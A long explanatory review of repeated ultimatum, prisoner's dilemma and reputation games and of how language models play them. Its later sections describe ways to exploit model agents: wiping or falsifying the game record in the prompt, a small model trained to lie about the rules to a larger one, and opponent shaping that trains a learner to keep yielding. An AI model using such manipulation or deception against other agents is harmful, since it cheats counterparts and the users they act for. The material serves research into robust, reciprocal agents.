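Rejecting is better when 4δ > 2, or δ > 0.5. The responder gives up 2 points now and gains 2 in every later round. More generally, rejecting an offer of a to get later offers of b is better when δ > a/b. Holding out for a small improvement therefore makes sense only in a long relationship. For example, δ must be above 2/3 to justify holding out for an increase from 2 to 3.

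Rejection may also fail. If a single rejection raises the offer to 4 with probability π and otherwise changes nothing, the condition becomes πδ/(1 − δ) > 1. With δ = 0.8, the rejection must work more than a quarter of the time.

The proposer has more to lose in any one round. Offering 2 again would earn 8 points if the responder accepts, while an offer of 4 that the responder is sure to accept would earn 6. Raising the offer is therefore better in that round if the proposer thinks another rejection is more than 25% likely. But the proposer can hold out too, and if the offer never rises, the responder loses 2 points with each rejection and gets nothing in return.

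*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) models this contest with two possible offers and two possible demands, high and low. A compliant proposer offers whatever the responder demanded in the previous round, and a compliant responder demands whatever the proposer last offered. A responder who always demands the high amount gets it from a compliant proposer from round two onwards. If both are compliant and start with a low offer and a high demand, they swap positions every round, so every second round ends in rejection. Two tit-for-tat players who get out of step also keep swapping moves.

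### Fairness as a reason to reject

People also reject low offers when there are no later rounds. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) points out that this is rational if the responder cares about fairness, norms or self-respect as well as money. The threshold below which people reject offers varies widely between studies. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the average responder rejected offers below about 33% of the money, but its own model of people's preferences predicts an average threshold of about 3%.

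A responder may reject an offer because it is unfair or to get better offers later. These two motives can look identical in the middle of a game, but they should lead to different behavior near a known ending. In the last round, rejecting cannot improve any future offer, so a purely strategic responder accepts whatever is offered. A responder who objects to unfairness still has a reason to reject, which can be an advantage because the proposer has to take the threat of rejection seriously even then.

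Most ultimatum game research on language models uses a single round. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises this research as showing that models reject low offers unless researchers explicitly tell them to maximise their own payoff, and that results vary widely between models and prompts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models, like people, rejected more offers when researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust. These results may reflect an attitude to unfairness or familiarity with a famous experiment. They can't show whether a model would reject an offer to get a better one, because a single-round game has no later offers.

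### Offers and demands by developer

Affonso's 38 games include the ultimatum game and the Nash demand game. In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand a share of 100 tokens. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money in the ultimatum game, close to the human average of 40% in a review of 37 papers. The same models demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game. Affonso reports that OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more, but gives no figures for them.

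The Anthropic models made cautious demands. Two players who each demand 41 tokens leave 18 unclaimed, and two who each demand 32 leave 36. Demanding less than half protects a deal against a greedy partner, but it also rewards greed, because a partner who knew of these demands could take 59 to 68 tokens without causing a breakdown.

Affonso concludes that a model's cooperativeness does not predict how aggressively it bargains. In games between models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% regardless of the models' cooperation rates in other games. He writes, for example, that a model that cooperates 70% of the time does not demand less. However, the only models that cooperated around 70% of the time were four larger Anthropic models, which never played against other models. The models that did play against each other cooperated at most 57% of the time.

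The differences between developers also give some evidence that cooperative models ask for less. Anthropic's models had the highest average cooperation rate of any developer, and their demands were in the lower half of the range. But there are few developers and no published correlation between the two measures, so the relationship is unclear.

These averages also don't measure firmness. Affonso's ultimatum games lasted ten rounds and his software calculated rejection rates, but the paper reports neither those rates nor how offers changed during a game. A model that first demands 50% and lowers its demand after one failure could have the same average as one that demands 41% in every round.

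### The same proposer and responder, round after round

Studies in which the same two models divide a new sum in each round seem to be rare. Some research calls haggling over a single sum an "ultimatum game". In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, two players alternate proposals for dividing one pool and get nothing if they reach the last round without agreeing. A player loses nothing by rejecting an early proposal as long as they agree in time. Because there is no second pool, a player also can't use a reputation for firmness to get a better deal later.

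The most detailed experiment on the repeated ultimatum game is in Guo's *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, which used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. One copy of the model proposed how to divide $100 and another accepted or rejected the offer, for a known total of five rounds. Guo told each copy to pretend to be a human who cared about maximising payoff and thinking strategically, and who either cared about fairness or was selfish. Each combination of proposer and responder played 100 games.

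| Proposer and responder | Average offer | Change after acceptance | Change after rejection | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | $28.55 | −$3.68 | +$6.24 | 5.0% |
| Selfish, fair | $30.94 | −$3.05 | +$4.93 | 17.8% |
| Fair, selfish | $38.83 | −$1.61 | +$4.00 | 0.6% |
| Fair, fair | $40.28 | −$0.82 | +$7.59 | 4.4% |

Proposers raised their offers after a rejection and lowered them after an acceptance, testing how little the responder would accept. They did not know whether the responder was fair or selfish, but they offered selfish responders about $1.92 less on average, presumably because those responders had accepted more of their earlier low offers.

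The fair responders also had a higher acceptance threshold. Guo's regression implies that, in round three against a selfish proposer, a fair responder was about as likely to reject an offer of $23 as to accept it. For a selfish responder, the figure was about $12. These thresholds are approximate because the regression assumes that rejection rates changed steadily from round to round, which they did not.

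Responders rejected about 140 of the 2,000 offers, including 72 in round three but only two in round one and one in round five. All 72 responders who rejected in round three said they hoped for better offers later, and about 80% mentioned that the offers had been getting worse. In the last two rounds, responders accepted 322 offers of $30 or less, and in about 80% of those cases they mentioned that few rounds remained.

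GPT-4 therefore rejected offers when doing so could improve later ones, and stopped when there was little left to gain. Even the fair responders almost never rejected an offer in round five, the last round, which suggests that their earlier rejections were mainly strategic rather than meant to punish low offers. Their concern for fairness still seems to have affected which offers they resisted. But the prompt had told them to think strategically and maximise their payoff, so a model without those instructions might behave differently.

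Holding out probably did not pay. When a selfish proposer faced a fair responder, the next offer was about $8 higher after a rejection than after an acceptance, taking both changes in the table together. If that difference lasted, a rejection in round three gained the responder about $16 over the remaining two rounds, so it was worthwhile only for an offer below $16. The published standard error implies that offers that low were uncommon. The true effect of a rejection may be even smaller, because responders rejected unusually low offers, which might have risen anyway.

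Proposers sometimes planned for rejection. In a transcript from *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), a simulated proposer with $1 to divide in each of five rounds decided to start at $0.50, drop to $0.40 after several acceptances, and add $0.10 after any rejection. The responder accepted every offer, including the lower ones, so the proposer had no reason to raise them again. This is only one example, but the plan closely matches the average behaviour in Guo's games.

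Rejections rose and fell similarly in a larger experiment. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave language models the profiles of real survey respondents and had 300 pairs play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0% of the money in round one to 26.9% in round ten. The rejection rate peaked at 19.0% in round seven and then fell to about 2%.

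The average opening offer was almost the same as the 41.0% in a separate single-round game, so the prospect of nine more rounds barely changed how proposers began. The drop in rejections at the end, when offers were lowest, again suggests that responders rejected partly to influence later rounds. They may also have become used to low offers. Guan and colleagues do not report how individual proposers responded to a rejection. They also do not name the model in their main text, so the result can't be tied to a particular system.

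## Opponents who exploit a model or train it to yield

A responder who rejects a low offer is trying to change what the proposer does next. An opponent can put similar pressure on a language model in three ways. It can exploit a weakness in how the model already plays, or influence what the model reads before each choice, such as the record of past rounds. If the model is still being trained on the games they play together, the opponent can also affect its weights.

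### A partner who never stops defecting

The simplest exploiter defects in every round. Against Forgiver, the strategy that Claude Sonnet 4's answers match, this opponent earns 5 and 1 in turn. If we weight each round by the chance that the game reaches it, the defector's average is

(1 − δ)(5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + …) = (5 + δ)/(1 + δ).

Against a player who always defects, Forgiver earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, an average of δ/(1 + δ). Against grim trigger, the same defector earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 5 − 4δ, and grim trigger averages δ.

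| Continuation probability (δ) | Defector against Forgiver | Forgiver | Defector against grim trigger | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 3.22 | 0.44 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 3.01 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

These averages follow from the definitions of the strategies and do not come from Pal and colleagues. To gain by defecting, a player must average more than the 3 points earned by steady cooperation, so the averages show how narrowly Forgiver fails to be an equilibrium strategy once the game can end.

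The equilibrium test measures only the opponent's gain, which is about 0.01 points a round at δ = 0.99. Forgiver loses about 2.5 points a round. An opponent trying only to maximize its own points has almost no reason to exploit Forgiver, but one that is trying to outscore the model, or is badly designed, could make the model lose many points without losing any itself.

The near-tie also depends on the standard payoffs, in which 5 + 1 equals 2 × 3. It disappears when defection earns more points, as in some of Pal and colleagues' payoff experiments.

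A similar calculation works for any memory-one strategy. Let a be the probability that the model cooperates after being exploited and b the probability that it cooperates after mutual defection. In a long game against a constant defector, the model cooperates in a share b/(1 − a + b) of rounds. The defector averages more than 3 only if that share is above one half, which requires a + b to exceed 1. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the sum is exactly 1. For Llama 3.3 70B it is 0.26 + 0.56 = 0.82, so the model can forgive some betrayals and still hold a constant defector's average below 3, because it cooperates less often after mutual defection.

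### Extortion

Constant defection is a poor way to exploit an opponent, because it gives them no reason to cooperate. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can do much better against an opponent who adapts. Press and Dyson found memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round, that force an unfair division of the payoffs on the other player. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

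Call a player's average payoff minus 1 its surplus, since 1 is what both get from mutual defection. An extortioner chooses its cooperation probabilities so that its own surplus is a fixed multiple of the other player's, whatever the other player does. With a multiple of 3, one such strategy under the standard payoffs is to:

- cooperate with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation
- cooperate with probability 7/13 after exploiting the other player
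- defect after being exploited and after mutual defection.

Suppose the other player always cooperates, and let f be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates too. The extortioner averages 3f + 5(1 − f) = 5 − 2f points a round and the other player averages 3f. The fixed multiple requires 4 − 2f = 3(3f − 1), so f = 7/11. The extortioner then averages about 3.73 points and the other player about 1.91.

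The cooperator is being treated unfairly, but it can't average more than 1.91 points a round, because full cooperation already gives both players the highest averages possible under this rule. Any change that raised its surplus would raise the extortioner's by three times as much. If it always defects, both end up with 1. A player that only adjusts its play to earn more will therefore learn to give in, but one that understands what is happening can refuse, giving up 0.91 points a round in the hope that the extortioner will relent. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which the responder faces the problem described in the previous section.

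Direct tests of language models against an extortioner seem to be rare, but long-run averages can be calculated from the strategies Pal and colleagues inferred. The table gives these averages for each strategy against a constant defector and against the extortioner described above.

| Strategy inferred for | Constant defector earns | Model earns | Extortioner earns | Model earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
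| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.54 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.72 | 0.57 | 2.82 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 0.70 | 1.89 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (Unconditional cooperator) | 5.00 | 0.00 | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The extortioner outscores four of the five models, but it would earn more from any of them by cooperating, because all five strategies are partners in an endless game and nobody can average more than 3 against a partner. Extortion is profitable only if the victim responds by cooperating more, which a fixed strategy of this kind never does. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) turns this into a general defence by identifying "unbending" strategies, such as win-stay, lose-shift. Against these, an extortioner who wants the highest payoff does best by offering an equal split.

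The numbers in the table apply only if the models keep following rules inferred from a single previous round. A model given a record of fifty rounds might detect the pattern and stop cooperating, or it might give in. The calculation doesn't account for either response.

Extortion also does badly as a general policy. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Knight, Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies. An extortioner with a multiple of 2 won 85% of its matches but came 200th on points, averaging 1.82 a turn. The top strategy won only 23% of its matches but averaged 2.94. The best performers, most of which came from automated training, cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. These strategies are more worrying opponents for a language model than a constant extortioner, because they would look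 friendly until they found a weakness.

Extortion is hard to detect in a short game. Knight and colleagues estimate a player's four cooperation probabilities from its past moves and measure how close these probabilities are to an extortionate strategy. In their 20-turn example, a known extortioner was exploited five times and cooperated in the next round only once, although its true probability of doing so was one half. The estimates did not meet the definition of extortion. A model playing ten rounds would have even fewer moves to estimate from.

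### How people respond to extortion

People resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortioners, with multiples of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, which means they never earn more than their partner in the long run. The students did not know that they were playing a program or how long the game would last. All four programs gave them a similar financial incentive to cooperate.

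| | Against extortioners | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation rate | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation rate in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Program's average payoff per round | €0.192 and €0.208 | €0.235 and €0.237 |

The extortioners outscored their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners did. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. A student who cooperated 10% less against the stronger extortioner lost about €0.011 a round and reduced the program's earnings by about €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues therefore treat withholding cooperation as a form of costly punishment, which is rarely visible in ordinary prisoner's dilemma experiments because defecting usually raises the defector's own payoff.

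By contrast, the later experiment in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that the extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. Once people had learned how the two programs behaved, they cooperated with both at similar rates. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The game's length and people's knowledge of their opponent changed together, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to learning and how much to knowing that the opponent was a machine. The second explanation is plausible, because there is little point in punishing a program that you expect never to change.

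Resistance may also fail against a person who is rewarded outside the game for winning. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the players did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, they earned less than generous players. Retaliation works by lowering the opponent's score in the game, so it can't deter someone whose main reward comes from elsewhere.

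### Working through the prompt

A language model knows about earlier rounds only from its prompt, which gives an opponent other ways to exploit it. The most obvious is to open a new session after each defection, so that the model has no record of it. Four of Pal and colleagues' five models cooperated in round one in all 50 trials, so this opponent would score 5 points against each of them every time. Even grim trigger would not protect a model, because it punishes only defections that the model has a record of.

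Keeping only part of the record is less dangerous. Suppose a model's prompt covers only the last three rounds, and the model defects whenever the prompt shows a defection by its opponent. It then punishes one defection for three rounds. The opponent gains 2 points by defecting but loses 9 by cooperating through the punishment, so a patient opponent still has good reason not to defect.

A false record could do more harm, because GPT-5 nearly always accepted punishment when the prompt showed that it had defected first. This helps end feuds, but anyone who could insert a false first defection into the record could exploit GPT-5 without retaliation. Llama 3.3 70B would be just as easy to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o retaliated even against deserved punishment, so they would be harder to fool, but they are worse at restoring cooperation after their own mistakes.

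An opponent can also benefit from knowing something that the model's prompt leaves out. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays 30 rounds but is told only that the game will probably continue. An opponent who knew the length could cooperate for 29 rounds and then defect in the last, after which the model could not respond.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between understanding an opponent and acting on that understanding. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating moves but kept choosing its own favourite. A model could likewise describe an opponent's exploitation correctly in its reasoning and still go on cooperating.

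If the two sides can exchange messages, an opponent can also lie. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, showed that a small model can learn to do this to a much larger one. They used a game that they call Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide coins in each round:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1.
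2. The players send each other one message.
3. Each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for too many in total, they get shares in proportion to their requests.
4. Both see the hands and the proposals before the next round.

The two players together earn the most if both tell the truth and all the coins go to whoever values them more. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so honest players do equally well over a long game.

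Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to maximise its own reward against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. The small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it was exploiting the larger one, and the gap kept growing. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it.

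The rules of rock, paper, scissors are well known, so GPT-OSS-120B probably knew enough to check the claim but didn't. It was running at low reasoning effort, and more effort might have prevented some of this. GPT-5 Nano, also at low effort, was exploitable too, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once. The attack needs many practice games against the target. That is realistic if a company sells everyone access to the same model, because an opponent can practise in private before the real negotiation.

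### Training a model to give in

In the cases so far, the victim's weights stayed fixed. If a model continues to learn from its games, an opponent can choose moves for their effect on what the model will learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Earlier methods worked with small neural networks but did not suit language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted opponent shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM.

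They used two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One was an ordinary learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Its prompt gave the rules and the result of the latest round. The other was the shaper. Training took place in trials, which worked as follows:

1. The two agents play an episode of 20 rounds, answering with a single letter each time.
2. The ordinary learner updates its weights to increase its reward per episode. The shaper's weights do not change.
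3. They play again, for a total of five episodes, and the ordinary learner updates after each one. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of all the outcomes in the trial, so it can see indirectly how the other agent is changing.
4. The shaper then updates its weights to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

Shaping is possible because the shaper is rewarded for its results across five episodes, while the ordinary learner is rewarded for its results in only one. The shaper can therefore learn to give up points in an early episode if this makes the other agent easier to exploit later.

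The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments paid 4 for exploiting a cooperator instead of the standard 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight. Both get 2 if they swerve and −5 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In matching pennies, one player gains exactly what the other loses. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average rewards per round:

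| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

Two ordinary learners always ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. When one of the agents was a shaper, the other cooperated almost all the time while the shaper defected. The shaper sharply reduced its cooperation early in training. It then held that level steady for a while, which kept the other agent cooperating, and finally cut its cooperation to almost nothing.

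Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that no extortioner could match the shaper's 3.96. An extortioner who earns more than 1 must leave its victim with more than 1 as well, so with these payoffs even an extremely greedy one could average no more than about 3.67. The shaper got more because its opponent earned less than it could have by always defecting.

That also makes the result look fragile. In an equilibrium, no player earns less than it could guarantee on its own. The victim's 0.10 therefore cannot be part of one, although the paper says shapers steer opponents towards "exploitable equilibria". Perhaps the victim didn't learn to defect because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, and so gets little evidence that defecting would earn it more. It might recover with longer training or more experimentation.

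In Chicken, by contrast, giving way is the other agent's best reply once the shaper is sure to go straight, because it scores 1 for swerving and −5 for going straight. Two ordinary learners also ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, but which agent gave way varied between runs. The shaper's opponent always gave way, because the shaper learned to stop swerving before the other agent had settled on a strategy. This outcome should be stable, since neither agent would gain by changing.

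Several checks support the claim that the shaper was influencing the other agent's learning. It averaged at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma whether its opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Less cooperative opponents took longer to exploit, because the shaper first had to encourage them to cooperate. Rewording the prompt did not prevent shaping. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes in the episode but kept its usual training schedule. Both agents went back to mutual defection, so the extra information alone was not enough for shaping.

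### Shaping for mutual benefit

The same method can help both players. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare is safer, because the player gets 3 if the other hunts a stag and 1 if the other also hunts a hare. Two ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96.

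Garcia Segura and colleagues also raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, so that it gained more from mutual cooperation than from exploiting its opponent. The opponent kept the ordinary payoffs and could still gain by defecting against a cooperator. All runs reached mutual cooperation, with average payoffs of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for its opponent. But when they rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected in equilibrium. This reward made the shaper easy to exploit, because cooperating with a defector still produces a higher total than defecting against it.

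Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a single model with two billion parameters, which could not reason in writing or send messages. They adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents but mostly kept the ordinary learners' settings the same. The limit that matters most for judging today's models is that the victim was learning directly from its rewards against the shaper, which a deployed model with fixed weights does not do. The risk would arise if a company trained its agents on their own past dealings, because a regular counterpart could then influence what they learned without access to the training process.

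### Training a model that is hard to exploit

Training could also undermine cooperation without a deliberate attack. When Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves and rewarded each agent for its own points, all the models became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started fairly cooperative and drifted into mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

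To avoid this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a choice is how much better it turned out than expected, and training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces an agent's own advantage in round t, written A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [the sum of γ^(t−k) · A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k].

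Here A₂(t) is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is a discount factor that gives recent rounds more weight. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has been doing. Training favours choices that also benefit the other player when the sum is positive, and choices that hurt the other player when it is negative. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment without being instructed to play tit-for-tat.

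The method worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. The trained agents averaged 2.96 points a round with each other, compared with 1.0 when Piche and colleagues removed the added term. They also defected against a constant defector after losing the first round. The results in Trust-and-Split show the trade-offs more clearly. In the next table, "cooperators" are agents trained to maximise both players' total reward, and "greedy agents" are trained to maximise only their own.

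| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Pairs of pure cooperators did best, but a greedy partner took most of a cooperator's gains. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earned only 30.0, less than the 41.6 that a second Advantage Alignment agent earned by cooperating. However, Advantage Alignment agents also took more than an equal share when they played cooperators. The gap was larger in a simpler splitting game without messages, where they averaged 134 to the cooperators' 102.7.

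Piche and colleagues then repeated the attack that had succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, training a new agent to earn as much as it could from a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead. Because it was trained only to increase its own reward, this is good evidence that reciprocity protects a model from an opponent that trains against it.

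Telling a model to reciprocate was less effective. An untrained model prompted to play something like tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not achieve robust cooperation in either splitting game. A defection is easy to identify in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas a player in Trust-and-Split has to decide whether a large request is greedy or reflects a winning hand.

Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs with Qwen-2.5 ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. The method also requires access to the other agent's rewards during training, which a developer has when training copies of its own model but not when the model learns from real counterparts. The successful defence used an agent with fixed weights, so it doesn't show whether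 an agent that was still learning would withstand a shaper.

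## Reputation among players who have not met before

In most of the games so far, the victim of a defection was the one who could punish it. If partners change every round, the victim may never meet the defector again, so another player has to do the punishing. Researchers call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity, in which players treat each other according to how they treated others. It depends on a record of each player's actions that reaches the player's next partners and is detailed enough for them to tell a selfish refusal from a justified one.

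### Why a list of past actions is not enough

In a donation game where a player can give up 1 point to give another player 3, Bob has just refused to help someone who had always helped others. Cara now has to decide whether to help Bob, and then Ann has to decide whether to help Cara. Ann helps everyone except players who have refused someone without good reason.

| What Ann can see | If Cara helps Bob | If Cara refuses Bob |
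|---|---|---|
| Only what Cara did | Cara gets 2, Bob gets 3 | Cara gets 0, Bob gets 0 |
| Also what Bob did earlier | Cara gets 2, Bob gets 3 | Cara gets 3, Bob gets 0 |

When Ann sees only Cara's action, Cara's refusal to help Bob looks the same as Bob's earlier refusal, so Ann refuses to help her too. Cara therefore does better by helping Bob, and Bob loses nothing by being selfish. When Ann can also see Bob's record, she excuses Cara's refusal, so Cara does better by refusing. Bob then ends up with 0 points. If he had helped earlier, he would have had 2, losing 1 point by helping and gaining 3 from Cara.

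But Bob's own refusal might have been justified. To check, Ann needs the record of the person he refused, and perhaps the records of that person's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a rule called Standing can sustain cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium if players have all these records. Every player starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting when all of their partners are good. Everyone cooperates with good players and defects against bad ones.

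With simpler or shorter records, they prove the weaker result that cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but the players may be relying on threats they would not want to carry out. That is Cara's situation in the first row of the table.

### Six models with changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, is the most direct comparison of fixed and changing partners among recent models. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both at low reasoning effort), Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o, all told to maximise their own points. The models played four games, with neutral labels for the options:

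- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and exploiting a cooperator 3.
- In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pot that grew by half and was then shared equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differed, both received the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
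- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

With changing partners, each player met a random opponent every round and saw a record of the last three rounds. A simple record listed both players' moves in the opponent's recent games. A fuller record also included earlier games played by the opponent's former partners and by those partners' own partners. The chance of another round was 80%, as in the games with a fixed partner, but the researchers ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight to reduce the influence of luck.

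The table uses the same scale as before, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for single games follow from the payoffs they report.

| Game | Single round | Fixed partner | New partners, simple record | New partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
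| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Reputation restored about half as much cooperation as playing repeatedly with a fixed partner did, and much of that gain came from the trust game. Reputation restored no cooperation in the traveller's dilemma.

The models cooperated less with the fuller record, even though it was supposed to solve Cara's problem. The gap is large only in the trust game, and the fuller record did slightly better in two of the five versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so I would not conclude that extra information is always harmful. Three rounds of history are also too few to work out everyone's standing, which removed much of the fuller record's theoretical advantage. The models may also have misread the record, which was a deeply nested list of matches.

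### Suspicion of players with good records

The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against opponents that had defected in the previous round. More surprisingly, they cooperated less with opponents that had just cooperated than with opponents that had no history.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Only in round one do all players lack a history, and at that point nobody has exploited the model. By the time the model meets someone with a good record, it may have lost points to several other players, and its own record may include defections. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the opponent's reputation with the effects of everything else that has changed since the start.

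The heavy punishment would also have led to more defection. Suppose a cooperative player meets a known defector and defects. Its own record now includes a defection, so its next partner is likely to defect against it, which adds a defection to that partner's record too. This process began early in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where all the models except the two Gemini versions chose the selfish option 50% to 100% of the time in the first round.

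The models' written reasoning is consistent with this general distrust. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for each decision. With changing partners, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions or strategy, far more than under any other arrangement. Explanations occasionally mentioned reciprocity with fixed partners, but not with changing ones.

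In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. This is still hard to explain, because theory predicts that payoffs should rise as a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. The pattern was less regular with the fuller record, and all of these figures come from only three runs per setting.

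Losing a fixed partner does not affect every model this way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with models from five open families. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. CoopEval's models, which tried to maximise their own points, responded more like people to losing a fixed partner.

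### Selection, contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. They began with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones grow over 1,000 steps. With fixed partners, average welfare rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that cooperate reliably with one another earn more as unreliable ones disappear, so cooperation spreads. In single rounds, welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

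No such figure exists for reputation, because the simulation needs a fixed payoff for each model against every other. When partners change, a model's payoff in a match also depends on what both players did earlier to third parties. We therefore don't know whether competition would strengthen reputation among these models or destroy it.

Two other arrangements did better without any history. A mediator is a published rule that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, for example by cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. A contract makes players give up or receive points depending on their actions, and takes effect only if everyone signs. The models proposed the designs and voted on them. Average welfare was 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, and selection raised both to about 1. A good contract makes cooperation earn more points whatever the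 other player does, so players don't have to judge each other's character. But someone has to enforce the transfers, and players have to trust a mediator to follow its rule.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

The results in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* are much more favourable to reputation. Its main experiment is a donation game in which players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it then writes a short public message about the donor's action, choosing one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical). All later players can read the full log of messages. Each player also keeps a memory of its own games and reflects on them before acting.

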